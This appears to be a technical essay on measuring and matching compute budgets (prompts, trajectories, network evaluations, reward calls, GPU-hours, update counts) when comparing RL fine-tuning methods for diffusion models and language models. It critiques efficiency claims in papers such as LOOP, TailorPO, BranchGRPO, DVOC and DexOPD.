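Two runs with equal batch sizes and equal numbers of updates are comparable only if their trajectories are comparable too. Offline methods mostly meet this condition because they learn from finished outputs in a file, but methods that generate their own samples often don't. One may generate every image separately, another may let 16 images share their first steps, and another may score each image ten times during denoising. A budget of 10,000 trajectories therefore involves different amounts of computation and information for each of these methods.

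### Five units of cost

Suppose GRPO generates eight images for one prompt, with 20 denoising steps each. This uses one prompt, eight trajectories, 160 network evaluations (forward runs of the denoising network), eight reward calls and some GPU time. Training adds more evaluations, because the program reruns the network with gradients on every denoising step it trains on.

For a language model, generated tokens are the equivalent of network evaluations. A 2,000-token answer and a 200-token answer each count as one trajectory, but the model generates ten times as many tokens for the longer one.

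| Unit | What it measures | Methods that look cheap by this count |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How many tasks or descriptions training uses | Those that generate many outputs per prompt |
| Trajectories | How many outputs the model generates | Those that do extra work on each output, such as scoring it at many steps |
| Network evaluations or tokens | How much work the generator does | Those that share steps between outputs or stop early |
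| Reward calls | The load on the reward model or the human judges | Those that apply one score to a whole trajectory |
| GPU-hours | The total computing time on a particular system | Those with simple losses or fast code |

A sampling step can take more than one network evaluation. Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make images follow their prompts more closely, combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it. Each step then takes two evaluations, so 20 steps take 40.

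The best unit depends on what is scarce. In the D3PO experiments with human judges, the 40,000 comparisons were probably the most expensive part, so reward calls would be a natural unit. Mathematics problems with verified answers can be hard to collect, which is a reason to count prompts. That reason is weaker for image generators, because a prompt such as "a cat riding a horse" takes almost no effort to write.

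### Prompts or images

Counting prompts instead of images makes a difference for LOOP (leave-one-out PPO) because it generates K images per prompt. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other K − 1 images. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first image gets an advantage of 1 and the others get about −0.33. Unlike GRPO, LOOP doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipped probability ratios, so it can make several updates on the same images.

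Gupta and colleagues define sample efficiency as the performance a method reaches with a given number of training prompts. By this definition, they find LOOP more efficient than PPO. They acknowledge that LOOP needs K sampling passes per prompt, so the computation it requires relative to PPO grows with K.

With K = 4 images per prompt, which the LOOP paper used for its example images, LOOP needs 4,000 images and 4,000 reward calls for 1,000 prompts. PPO with one image per prompt needs 1,000 of each. To be more efficient per image as well, LOOP would have to reach the same reward with fewer than a quarter of the prompts PPO uses. A higher reward after the same number of prompts doesn't show this, because LOOP has learned from four times as many images. A per-image comparison would give PPO 4,000 prompts, or let it use each of the 1,000 prompts four times.

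Gupta and colleagues justify their unit by saying that training set size is often the main constraint when the reward model is expensive to run. But an expensive reward model is a reason to count reward calls instead, and LOOP makes K of them per prompt.

They also use "sample" to mean a trajectory when they call REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, sample inefficient because it can use each trajectory for only one update. LOOP needs fewer trajectories because it reuses them, and fewer prompts because it generates more trajectories for each. A single figure for "sample efficiency" can't describe both effects.

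### Scoring half-finished images

Stepwise methods make the number of images an even less reliable measure. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier stepwise method, step-aware preference optimization (SPO) by Liang and colleagues. SPO compares candidates that start from the same half-finished image. To judge them, it trains a separate reward model for noisy images before fine-tuning begins. A count of fine-tuning samples leaves out the data and computing time that this training takes.

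Ren and colleagues' TailorPO works with an ordinary reward model. At a training step, the network predicts the mean of a normal distribution for the next, slightly less noisy image, and the program draws two candidates from that distribution. The network then predicts the finished image from each candidate, and the reward model scores the two predictions. Training applies the DPO loss to the two candidates. The next denoising step starts from the candidate with the higher score, and the program discards the other.

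In the TailorPO experiments, each image took 20 denoising steps, and the method trained on five of them. It scores two candidates at each of those five steps, so one image needs ten reward calls, compared with one in DDPO or D3PO. It also needs at least 25 network evaluations instead of 20, because the network has to run on the five losing candidates. If the weights change before the winner continues, the network has to run on the winner again, which brings the total to 30.

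Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on a total of 10,000 samples but did not define "sample". If a sample is a finished image, TailorPO made 100,000 reward calls and DDPO made 10,000. If every scored candidate is a sample, both made 10,000 reward calls, but TailorPO completed only 1,000 images while DDPO completed 10,000.

On an automatic aesthetic score, the original generator reached 5.79, SPO 5.89, D3PO 6.46, DDPO 6.57 and TailorPO 6.66. TailorPO's lead of 0.09 over DDPO is hard to interpret when the number of reward calls may differ tenfold. The ablation experiments suggest that extra calls aren't the main cause of TailorPO's results. The score was 6.40 with three training steps per image (6 reward calls), 6.74 with five (10 calls) and 6.61 with ten (20 calls), so it didn't rise consistently with the number of calls. Starting both candidates from the same half-finished image, instead of ranking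 the steps of two separate trajectories, raised the score from 6.40 to 6.69 without extra reward calls. Running DDPO with as many reward calls as TailorPO would be a more direct test.

The variant TailorPO-G reached 6.96. It adjusts the winning candidate to raise its predicted reward, then checks the new score. This adds a reward call and a backward pass through the reward model to every training step. The method also requires a differentiable reward, while DDPO needs only the scores.

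Reward calls also differ in accuracy. To test the scores of predicted images, Ren and colleagues took 100 partly finished images at each of several stages and completed each one 100 times. With the original generator, the predicted aesthetic score was off by an average of about 5 percent at 12 steps before the end and 0.5 percent at one step before the end. For JPEG file size, the errors were 23 and 0.7 percent. Because a call on an early prediction is less reliable than a call on a finished image, the two should have separate totals.

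### Sixteen images from one tree

Branching methods have the opposite problem, because counting finished images overstates how much computation they use. *BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for image and video generators. The generator starts from one sample of random noise. At certain steps, it draws two random perturbations instead of one, so each half-finished image continues as two. With splits at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9, one noise sample produces 16 finished images.

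The reward model scores all 16 finished images. The program then works backward through the tree, giving each half-finished image a value equal to the average reward of the images that grew from it, weighted toward more probable paths. It applies GRPO's advantage formula to the values of all half-finished images at the same step, and each result becomes the advantage of the denoising step that produced that image. Ordinary GRPO instead gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage.

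The savings come from the steps before the splits. The network predicts the centre of the next step once, and both children of a split can use that prediction. With 20 steps, numbered 0 to 19, the count is:

| Steps | Images in progress | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4–6 | 4 | 12 |
| 7–9 | 8 | 24 |
| 10–19 | 16 | 160 |
| Total | | 203 |

Sixteen separate trajectories would take 16 × 20 = 320 evaluations, so the tree saves 37 percent. Most of the remaining evaluations come after the last split, so splitting later saves more. Moving the splits to steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 would reduce the total to 135.

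Li and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 13.68 evaluations per image, or about 219 for the tree. That matches the number of states in the tree, from the initial noise to the 16 finished images. The network doesn't have to run on finished images, so the tree needs only 203 evaluations. Their figures for the other two schedules fit the same rule. Counting finished images in the tree slightly understates the savings, because they count 20 evaluations for an ordinary image, not 21.

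The experiments compared BranchGRPO with DanceGRPO and with MixGRPO, which trains on only a few of the denoising steps for each image. All runs fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev. HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward are reward models trained on human preferences.

| Method | Trained evaluations per image | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 20 | 698 | 0.360 | 1.612 |
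| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 12 | 469 | 0.353 | 1.517 |
| MixGRPO | 5 | 289 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| BranchGRPO | 13.68 | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| BranchGRPO, width pruning | 8.625 | 314 | 0.364 | 1.609 |
| BranchGRPO, depth pruning | 8.625 | 314 | 0.369 | 1.625 |
| BranchGRPO-Mix | 4.25 | 148 | 0.363 | 1.598 |

Without pruning, BranchGRPO took 29 percent less time than DanceGRPO with all steps, close to the 32 percent reduction in evaluations. Its HPS-v2.1 score was slightly higher and its ImageReward score slightly lower, so branching alone mostly improved speed.

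The larger time savings also depend on pruning, which skips some gradient calculations but leaves generation and scoring unchanged. Width pruning trains on only some of the finished images, such as the better of each final pair. Depth pruning skips the gradient calculations for a moving window of four denoising steps. Li and colleagues report a reduction of nearly 55 percent, from 698 to 314 seconds, but that compares a pruned method with an unpruned one. DanceGRPO takes 469 seconds when it also skips steps, which makes the reduction 33 percent.

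The two DanceGRPO runs also show why generation and training need separate counts. Skipping the gradient for eight steps saved 229 seconds, or about 29 seconds per step. At that rate, training on all 20 steps takes about 570 of the 698 seconds, leaving roughly 6 seconds per step for generation and everything else. A trained evaluation took more than four times as long as one used only for generation, so a paper that counts only the evaluations used to generate images leaves out most of the computing time.

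### A random window of branches

*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) uses a different kind of tree. It branches within one window of consecutive steps, where each half-finished image continues as several, each with its own random perturbation. Outside the window, the sampler takes deterministic steps. After scoring the finished images, TreeGRPO computes a GRPO advantage for each and passes these back to the earlier steps as weighted averages. It trains only on the steps inside the window.

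At the start of each epoch, the program picks the window's first step at random, favoring early steps because Ding and Ye expect most of the useful corrections to happen there. The number of model evaluations per image therefore varies. With a 20-step sampler, a four-step window and two children per split, the tree produces 16 images. If the window opens at step 0, the tree needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 evaluations inside the window and 16 for each of the remaining 16 steps, or 271 in total. If it opens at step 8, the shared beginning takes 8 evaluations and the total falls to 151. A single average has to weight each window position by how often it occurred.

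Ding and Ye report that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster than earlier GRPO methods. The speedup may come both from using less compute to generate each image and from learning faster from each image, because the tree also gives every trained step its own advantage. Plotting reward against network evaluations as well as time would help separate the two effects.

### What related images are worth

Images from one tree share some of their generation steps, so their rewards tend to rise and fall together. If the shared steps produce a poor composition, all the images may score badly. Sixteen such images therefore provide less information about the prompt than 16 independent ones.

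A standard formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose each of $n$ rewards has variance $V$, and the average correlation between two of them is $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(nV + n(n-1)\rho V\Big) = \frac{V}{n}\Big(1+(n-1)\rho\Big)$$

For $m$ independent rewards, it would be $V/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of images:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

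With a correlation of 0.2, 16 images have an effective number of 16/(1 + 3) = 4. The tree's 203 evaluations could have generated ten independent images, which would estimate the prompt's average reward better. The tree would do better only if the correlation were below about 0.04. Making the tree larger hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.2, 81 images have an effective number of 4.8, and no number of images can bring it above 5.

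An average correlation of 0.2 doesn't require all the images to look alike. In the tree with splits at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9, each image has one relative that separated from it at step 9, two that separated at step 6, four at step 3 and eight at step 0. If the correlations with these groups are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, in that order, the average over all 15 relatives is 0.2. These values are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the generator, the reward and the prompt.

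To check whether branching reduces diversity, Li and colleagues generated 4,096 images with each of DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO and found that the two sets had very similar distributions. They also proved that each image from a tree, taken alone, has the same distribution as one from an ordinary trajectory. Neither result rules out correlation between images from the same tree. A set of 16 images from each of 256 trees can be as varied as 4,096 independently generated images even if each tree contains near-copies.

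Ding and Ye give a proof that averaging over branches reduces the variance of an advantage, assuming the branches are independent once the half-finished image they share is fixed. Under that assumption, averaging reduces the effect of randomness after the split, but not of randomness before it, which every branch inherits.

The effective number can also make branching look worse than it is, because it measures only the loss from covering fewer compositions than independent sampling. Branching also allows more precise comparisons between continuations of the same composition. GRPO learns from differences between rewards, and the rewards of two branches can differ only because of the steps after the split. Two independent images would also differ in composition, which makes the effect of the later steps harder to see.

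DanceGRPO's images aren't independent either, since they share their initial noise. A fair comparison would measure the effective number of independent images per group for both methods. For each of a few prompts, the experimenter can generate many groups with each method. The initial noise has to differ between groups. Dividing the variance of single-image rewards by the variance of the group averages then gives the effective number without estimating any correlations.

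### Equal samples, unequal time

Even without branching, two methods can use the same number of trajectories and differ widely in computing time. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*. They fine-tuned the image generator Z-Image-Turbo with five methods, including their own, DVOC. Every update used 48 prompts with 12 trajectories each, or 576 in total. All the methods used the same prompts, the same combined reward and eight GPUs, with the reward models on those GPUs. The average times per update over 100 updates were:

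| Method | Trained evaluations per trajectory | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1 | 272.9 |
| DRTune | 3 | 337.2 |
| DiffusionOPSD | 1 | 396.8 |
| DVOC | 3 | 456.5 |
| DiffusionNFT | 8 | 962.3 |

DiffusionNFT took about 3.5 times as long as ReFL. It trains on eight half-finished states per trajectory, while ReFL trains on one. ReFL and DRTune, which pass the reward model's gradient back into the generator, stop generating at a late step, so their 576 trajectories don't all end in finished images. DiffusionOPSD trains on one state but first uses the reward model's gradient to construct two targets, a better image and a worse one. DVOC constructs one improved target from each finished image and trains the generator to move toward it.

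Wang and colleagues compared the models after 20 updates, or 11,520 trajectories per method. On HPSv3++, one of the two reward models used in training, the untrained generator scored 6.72. ReFL reached 12.22, DRTune 12.70, DiffusionOPSD 13.56 and DVOC 13.79, while DiffusionNFT fell to 2.70. Wang and colleagues state that the methods did not use equal amounts of compute and that broader claims would need several training seeds and matched time budgets.

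By their measurements, DVOC took about two and a half hours for 20 updates. In that time, ReFL could have made roughly 33 updates, DiffusionOPSD 23 and DiffusionNFT 9. The three extra updates might not have been enough for DiffusionOPSD to catch up with DVOC. Between updates 20 and 100, DVOC gained an average of about 0.04 points per update on a slightly different version of the score. At that rate, three updates would add about 0.1 points, less than half of the 0.23-point gap. But progress may have been faster just after update 20, and with one training seed, the gap itself could be due to chance.

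Before training, ReFL and DRTune both used 512 prompts to put the reward on a standard scale. The trajectory count does not include these prompts. Their number is small compared with 11,520 trajectories, but it could matter in a shorter experiment.

### When GPU-hours measure the method and when they measure the code

GPU-hours are an attractive common unit because they include everything. A difference in GPU-hours reflects the method itself when the extra time comes from work that any implementation would have to do. In separate runs, Wang and colleagues trained DVOC on one, two or three states per trajectory and measured 325.8, 391.2 and 458.0 seconds per update, or about 66 seconds for each extra state. At that rate, DiffusionNFT's five additional states would account for about 330 seconds of the 506-second gap between it and DVOC. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from the method,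 although different code could change the time each state takes.

Li and colleagues report that one DanceGRPO step with 81 images takes more than 3,500 seconds, compared with 680 for BranchGRPO. With three children at each of the four default splits, BranchGRPO's tree needs 928 network evaluations instead of 1,620. Sharing steps therefore explains a speedup of about 1.7 times, but the measured speedup is more than 5 times. The rest must come from something else, such as pruning or more efficient use of the GPUs, and only part of it would carry over to another laboratory's code.

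GPU-hours depend heavily on the code when the methods come from different repositories. One script may generate images one at a time and another in groups that fill the GPU's memory. In language-model training, one script may generate answers with a specialised engine while another uses the slower generation function of a general library. Times can differ severalfold even when the token counts are identical. A team can also distort the comparison by running reward models on extra GPUs and leaving those out of the total.

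Running all the methods in one codebase on the same hardware removes many of these differences, but developers have usually spent more time optimizing the code for their own new method. It helps to time generation, scoring and training separately and check whether each time grows in proportion to the corresponding count. Suppose a method needs twice as many reward calls. If scoring takes twice as long, the extra time comes from the method itself, but if it takes ten times as long, the code needs checking before anyone ranks the methods by GPU-hours.

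A team with a fixed computing budget may reasonably choose the recipe that runs fastest today, whatever makes it fast. But a claim that one method is inherently more efficient than another needs rollout counts as well as running times.

### What to report

| Quantity | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The number of different prompts and how often training uses each |
| Trajectories | Finished and unfinished outputs separately, including those discarded before training |
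| Groups | Outputs per prompt, shared initial noise, the steps at which branches split |
| Network evaluations or tokens | Separate totals for generation and training, with any doubling from guidance |
| Reward calls | Separate totals for finished outputs and predictions from half-finished ones |
| Effective number | For outputs that share steps or noise, the value measured from group averages |
| GPU-hours | Time for generation, scoring and training, with the GPU type and all GPUs that run reward models |
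| Preparation | Calibration runs, extra reward models and any other cost before the first update |

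## Matching sample counts and update frequency together

It is good practice to report the number of trajectories, the batch size and the number of weight updates separately, but an experimenter can't choose them independently because one equation links them. Fixing some of them for two methods determines the rest, which may differ between the methods.

### The equation

A run generates $N$ trajectories and trains on a share $f$ of them, so $f \times N$ trajectories reach the training step. If the program goes through each of these $E$ times, it processes $E \times f \times N$ trajectories in total, counting repeats. Each weight update takes $B$ of them, the effective batch size. The number of weight updates is therefore

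$$U = \frac{E \, f \, N}{B}$$

The same equation holds for a single sampling round. $N$ is then the number of trajectories generated in that round, and $U$ is the update frequency. A preference pair counts as two trajectories. For an offline method, the number of stored outputs replaces $f \times N$.

The share $f$ falls below 1 when a pair method keeps only some of its outputs, or when a program drops groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) lists several recent variants of GRPO, including CPPO, PODS and GFPO, that generate a full group of answers and then filter or prune it before training.

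One equation links the five quantities, so choosing any four fixes the fifth. For two methods to have the same $N$ and the same $U$, they need the same value of $E \times f / B$. If they keep different shares of their trajectories ($f$), they must also differ in the number of passes ($E$) or the batch size ($B$). Matching all five would require changing how one method selects its samples, which may be part of what distinguishes the methods.

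### Thirty-two prompts, eight trajectories each

A sampling round with 32 prompts and 8 trajectories per prompt produces 256 trajectories. A group method such as GRPO trains on all of them, so with an effective batch of 64 it makes 256/64 = 4 updates.

A pair method scores the same 256 trajectories but keeps only the best and the worst for each prompt. That leaves 32 pairs, or 64 trajectories, so $f$ is 1/4. With the same batch of 64, it makes one update per round. After 250 rounds, both methods have generated 64,000 trajectories and made 64,000 reward calls, but the group method has made 1,000 updates and the pair method 250. A paper could truthfully report equal rollout budgets, batch sizes and learning rates for this comparison.

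There are three obvious ways to give the pair method four updates per round. The last column of the table applies when trajectories for the same prompt stay in the same batch.

| Setup | Share used ($f$) | Passes ($E$) | Batch ($B$) | Updates per round | Prompts behind each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 8 |
| Best and worst, unchanged | 1/4 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 32 |
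| Best and worst, smaller batch | 1/4 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Best and worst, four passes | 1/4 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| Four disjoint pairs per prompt | 1 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 8 |

With a batch of 16 trajectories, the pair method averages each update over 8 pairs instead of 32. If the pairs are independent, this doubles the gradient's random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The method also needs a new learning rate, as after any change of batch size. Both methods now learn from 8 prompts per update, although their batch sizes are 16 and 64. The remaining difference is that the pair method uses two trajectories per prompt, as its own rule requires, while the other uses eight.

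**Making four passes** keeps the batch at 64 and the gradient noise of each update low, but all four updates use the same 32 pairs. The model can therefore start to fit accidents of those pairs, such as a scoring mistake by the reward model. The group method uses new trajectories in every update, although the same older weights generated all of them.

Ranking the eight trajectories by reward and pairing first with eighth, second with seventh, third with sixth and fourth with fifth gives four pairs that use each trajectory once. All the quantities in the equation now match, but the reward gap varies between pairs. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average, and the other three pairs differ by about 1.70, 0.95 and 0.31. The DPO loss ignores the size of the gap, so it treats the nearly tied fourth pair the same as the first,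 even though a noisy reward model orders that fourth pair not much better than at random.

Rewards of 0 and 1 cause a different problem. If two of the eight answers to a mathematics question are right, only two of the four disjoint pairs can contain both a right and a wrong answer. The other two are ties and provide no preference signal, so $f$ for that prompt drops to 1/2 and the counts no longer match.

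The choice among these depends on the claim. Four disjoint pairs come closest to a fair comparison of losses, because both losses then use the same trajectories. For a comparison of complete methods, where picking the best and worst trajectories is part of the pair method, I expect most readers would find the batch of 16 fairest.

Alternatively, one can change the group method. With a batch of 256, it makes one update per round, like the unchanged pair method, and each update in both methods covers all 32 prompts. Both methods then make a quarter as many updates for the same number of trajectories, but every update uses samples from the current weights.

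### Training on an older model's samples

When a round has four updates, only the first uses samples from the current model. By the fourth, the model has changed three times since it generated the samples. This gap between the model that generated the samples and the model being trained is called staleness. All three changes to the pair method introduce staleness because they raise the update frequency from one update per round to four.

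Policy-gradient methods correct for staleness with importance ratios, the probability ratios that let DDPO make several updates on the same images. In principle, weighting by these ratios gives the right average for the current model. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If each token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 1 percent more likely, the answer's ratio is about 21,000, and that answer outweighs the rest of the batch.

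Most implementations therefore use a separate ratio for each token or denoising step. This keeps the ratios manageable but corrects less of the mismatch between the old and current models. Each ratio adjusts for how likely the next token was given the text so far, but the old model wrote that text. If the current model would have started its answer differently, the ratios on later tokens can't correct for that.

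PPO's clipping limits the ratio further. With a ratio $r$, an advantage $A$ and a clip range $\epsilon$, training maximises

$$\min\big(r A,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If an output with a positive advantage has reached a ratio of 1.5, the expression is constant at $1.2A$, so the output contributes no gradient. Clipping prevents old samples from pushing the model further in the same direction by ignoring some of them, so a method with many updates per round may effectively train on fewer than $f \times N$ trajectories.

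A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with DDPO on 1,600 prompts, using clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.2. The reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. They report that many ratios had reached the clipping limit, and attribute the collapse to the small gradients that remained. But small gradients alone would make training stall, and the reward fell, so something else probably went wrong too. They didn't vary the number of updates per round, so the experiment doesn't show how much staleness contributed.

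*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows a similar trade-off in theory for the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference. Many programs estimate this penalty from sampled probability ratios and then clip it. A tighter limit reduces the sampling noise but changes the objective, and more samples don't remove the resulting error. This result concerns the ratio to the reference, not PPO's ratio to the previous weights, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

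Staleness affects pair methods differently. The DPO loss contains no ratio to the weights that generated the samples, and it trains on a fixed file of pairs that may be years old. Stale pairs therefore remain valid training data for DPO, but they become less relevant because they compare outputs the current model might no longer produce. The loss also reduces a pair's influence as the model learns to separate its two responses. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula. For an untrained pair, this factor is 0.5. Once $d$ reaches 3, it is 0.43 with β = 0.1 but only 0.18 with β = 0.5. Four passes over the same pairs thus weaken later updates much more when β is large.

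Equal update frequencies therefore don't mean equal harm from staleness. One way to check its effect is to run each method twice, with one update per round and then with four, keeping the total number of trajectories the same. If the methods rank the same both times, staleness doesn't explain the ranking.

### How to divide a budget

Even with $f = 1$, one pass and no staleness, two runs with the same rollout budget can train quite differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this case for language models that learn from right-or-wrong rewards. They made one update from each batch of fresh trajectories, so the batch is the number of prompts $P$ times the group size $n$, and the equation becomes

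$$N = P \times n \times U$$

A budget of 1,048,576 trajectories with 32 prompts per batch allows 4,096 updates at a group size of 8, or 64 updates at a group size of 512. Both runs generate the same number of trajectories, but the second gets 1/64 as many updates, each based on 64 times as many trajectories.

Cheng and colleagues tried batches of 32 to 1,024 prompts and group sizes of 8 to 2,048, leaving out combinations too large for their hardware. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems. The easy set contained problems the model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time before training, and the hard set contained problems it solved at most about 6 percent of the time. The researchers scaled the learning rate with the batch size. For each budget, they looked for the division that gave the highest reward on held-out problems. The study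 took about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours.

The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per batch, runs with small groups improved quickly but plateaued early, while runs with large groups started more slowly but kept improving. The best size levelled off at 512 on the easy problems, where groups of 2,048 did no better, and at a smaller size on the hard problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that very large groups waste trajectories on problems the model never solves, while smaller groups leave more updates for problems it can already sometimes solve.

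When the total batch was fixed instead, the best setup on the easy problems shifted from more prompts with smaller groups to fewer prompts with larger groups as the number of updates increased. The hard problems showed no such steady trend. Varying the number of prompts per batch changed the reward less than varying group size did, by 1.9 versus 9.2 percent on the easy set and 2.2 versus 3.1 percent on the hard set.

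Simple theory predicts the opposite result. For a single problem, more updates should help more than larger groups, because part of the remaining error shrinks only with the number of updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where learning one problem undoes progress on another. They compared groups of 8 and 128 on the same budget. With groups of 8, the model ended up almost never solving some problems from the easy set that it had solved at least 30 percent of the time before training. With groups of 128, progress was more even across problems.

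They also tested whether large groups help only by making the average reward in the advantage formula more accurate. One run generated 256 answers per problem, calculated the advantages from all of them and trained on a random 64. It did about as well as a run that generated only 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256. Lowering $f$ from 1 to 1/4 therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the extra answers. This result may not apply to pair methods, because the best and worst of eight are not a random selection. But it does suggest that when $f$ is low, the extra trajectories are worth generating only if the ones kept are more useful for training than a random selection.

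More trajectories per prompt can't replace a varied set of prompts, however. When Cheng and colleagues reduced the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. A formula from Tang and colleagues gives some intuition. They bound the error in estimating a fixed model's average reward from $m$ prompts with $k$ outputs each. The bound is proportional to

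$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mk}}$$

Starting from 32 prompts with 8 outputs each, doubling the outputs per prompt lowers this sum by about 8 percent, while doubling the prompts lowers it by 29 percent. Either change adds 256 outputs. The formula applies to measuring a model, not training one, so it doesn't show which division trains best.

### Identical settings or each method's best

The findings of Cheng and colleagues complicate the usual advice to give every method the same settings. Suppose a paper compares GRPO with a best-and-worst pair method, using a group size of 8 and a large budget for both. GRPO may already have plateaued, since small groups plateau early, but there is no obvious reason why the same size would suit the pair method. On a fixed budget, moving from groups of 8 to groups of 16 widens the average gap between the pair method's best and worst outputs by about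 24 percent for normally distributed rewards, but halves the number of pairs. GRPO still trains on every output. The same group size may therefore be close to the best value for one method and far from it for the other.

The size of this effect for real pairs of methods is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with PPO and with CISPO, another method that clips importance ratios. Larger groups again worked better at larger budgets. With PPO, this pattern was clear on the hard problems, but the larger group sizes were harder to tell apart on the easy ones. They didn't retune the other settings extensively for either method, and they didn't test any pair method.

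Identical settings still have advantages. They require only one run per method, anyone can check them, and they prevent the experimenter from searching harder for good settings for a favoured method. They are also the natural choice for a narrow question, such as what happens when a laboratory changes only the loss in its pipeline. Few laboratories have the resources to run a search as large as the one above to find the best division for each method.

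A small sweep over group sizes gets most of the benefit. With a budget of 1,048,576 trajectories and 32 prompts per batch, both methods could run with groups of 8, 32 and 128, giving 4,096, 1,024 and 256 updates. If one method wins at all three sizes, the way the budget was divided is unlikely to explain its lead. If it wins at 8 and loses at 128, the paper should report both results, because a reader with a larger budget may need the opposite recommendation. I would treat a ranking from a single shared group size as provisional, especially if that size comes from the new method's own recipe.

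Some methods can't be tested if every prompt must get the same number of trajectories. Zong and colleagues' CERO divides a fixed total of trajectories unevenly across prompts. It estimates the chance $p$ that the model will solve each problem and favours problems where $p(1-p)$ is large. This value is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves 90 percent of the time. In each pass through the prompts, a problem gets either the maximum number of trajectories or none. A comparison with GRPO can match the total $N$ and the batch size, but using the same group size for every prompt would turn CERO back into GRPO.

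### A thousand updates each

*DexOPD* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2026) equalises the number of weight updates. Its method trains one image generator, the student, to combine the skills of three specialist models, its teachers. The student generates an image, and at each denoising step it learns to move toward what the relevant teacher would have done, and somewhat beyond. To add a reward signal, DexOPD generates three more images from the same initial noise, using exaggerated versions of the student's recent changes, and scores all four to find a direction of improvement.

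All the methods ran for 1,000 updates. The table shows the four distillation methods, which learn from the same kind of teachers, and a run of DexOPD with a smaller batch. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. OCR tests whether text in the image is legible, and the aesthetic score is an automatic rating of visual appeal.

| Method | Trajectories trained on per update | Trajectories generated per update | Hours for 1,000 updates | GenEval | OCR | Aesthetic |
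|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionOPD | 72 | 72 | 7.2 | 0.9543 | 0.9371 | 6.1820 |
| DreOPD | 24 | 24 | 2.7 | 0.9622 | 0.9354 | 6.2182 |
| STEP-OPD | 72 | 72 | 9.0 | 0.9562 | 0.9378 | 6.2813 |
| DexOPD | 72 | 288 | 18.9 | 0.9736 | 0.9515 | 6.4875 |
| DexOPD, small batch | 24 | 96 | 7.1 | 0.9680 | 0.9488 | 6.4857 |

With $U$ fixed at 1,000, DreOPD generated 24,000 images in the whole run and DexOPD generated 288,000, twelve times as many. Staleness also differs, because DiffusionOPD makes one update per round, DexOPD two and DreOPD three. DexOPD's second update in a round uses images and targets produced before the first. This staleness probably does less harm than it would in a policy-gradient method, since a teacher can give a valid target for any half-finished image, whichever weights produced it.

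Two additional experiments make the comparison much more informative than equal update counts alone would. In the first, DexOPD trained with a small batch took about as long as DiffusionOPD and beat it on all three scores. The second used the full batch but removed the reward signal, so the extra images played no part in training. DexOPD then scored 0.9669 on GenEval, 0.9408 on OCR and 6.4410 on the aesthetic score, still ahead of all three competing distillation methods. However, its lead over the best competitor fell from 0.0114 to 0.0047 on GenEval and from 0.0137 to 0.0030 on OCR. Its aesthetic lead shrank proportionally less, from 0.21 to 0.16.

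It is unclear how much the extra images add. Turning on the reward signal at the default strength raised GenEval by 0.0067. But across the ten strengths that Ke and colleagues tried, GenEval ranged from 0.9526 to 0.9743 with no steady trend, so that gain could easily be chance.

DreOPD looks better on GenEval if time is the limit. Its full run takes 2.7 hours, in which small-batch DexOPD would make about 380 updates. At update 400, DexOPD's GenEval score was 0.9462, below DreOPD's 0.9622, and it passed DreOPD's score only between updates 700 and 800. DexOPD was already ahead on OCR and aesthetics at update 400. A team that has three hours and cares mainly about placing objects correctly might reasonably choose DreOPD, although it comes second in a table based on equal updates.

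The paper's reinforcement-learning baselines also get 1,000 updates, but they start without the specialist teachers that the distillation methods use. DiffusionNFT, trained on all three tasks at once, reached a GenEval reward of 0.7029. The GenEval teacher, which scored 0.9534, was itself trained with DiffusionNFT on that task alone. The distillation methods' 1,000 updates don't include this earlier training. As with an existing preference dataset, that is fair for a team that already has the teachers, but not for one that would have to train them first.

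### A baseline with more samples and a lower score

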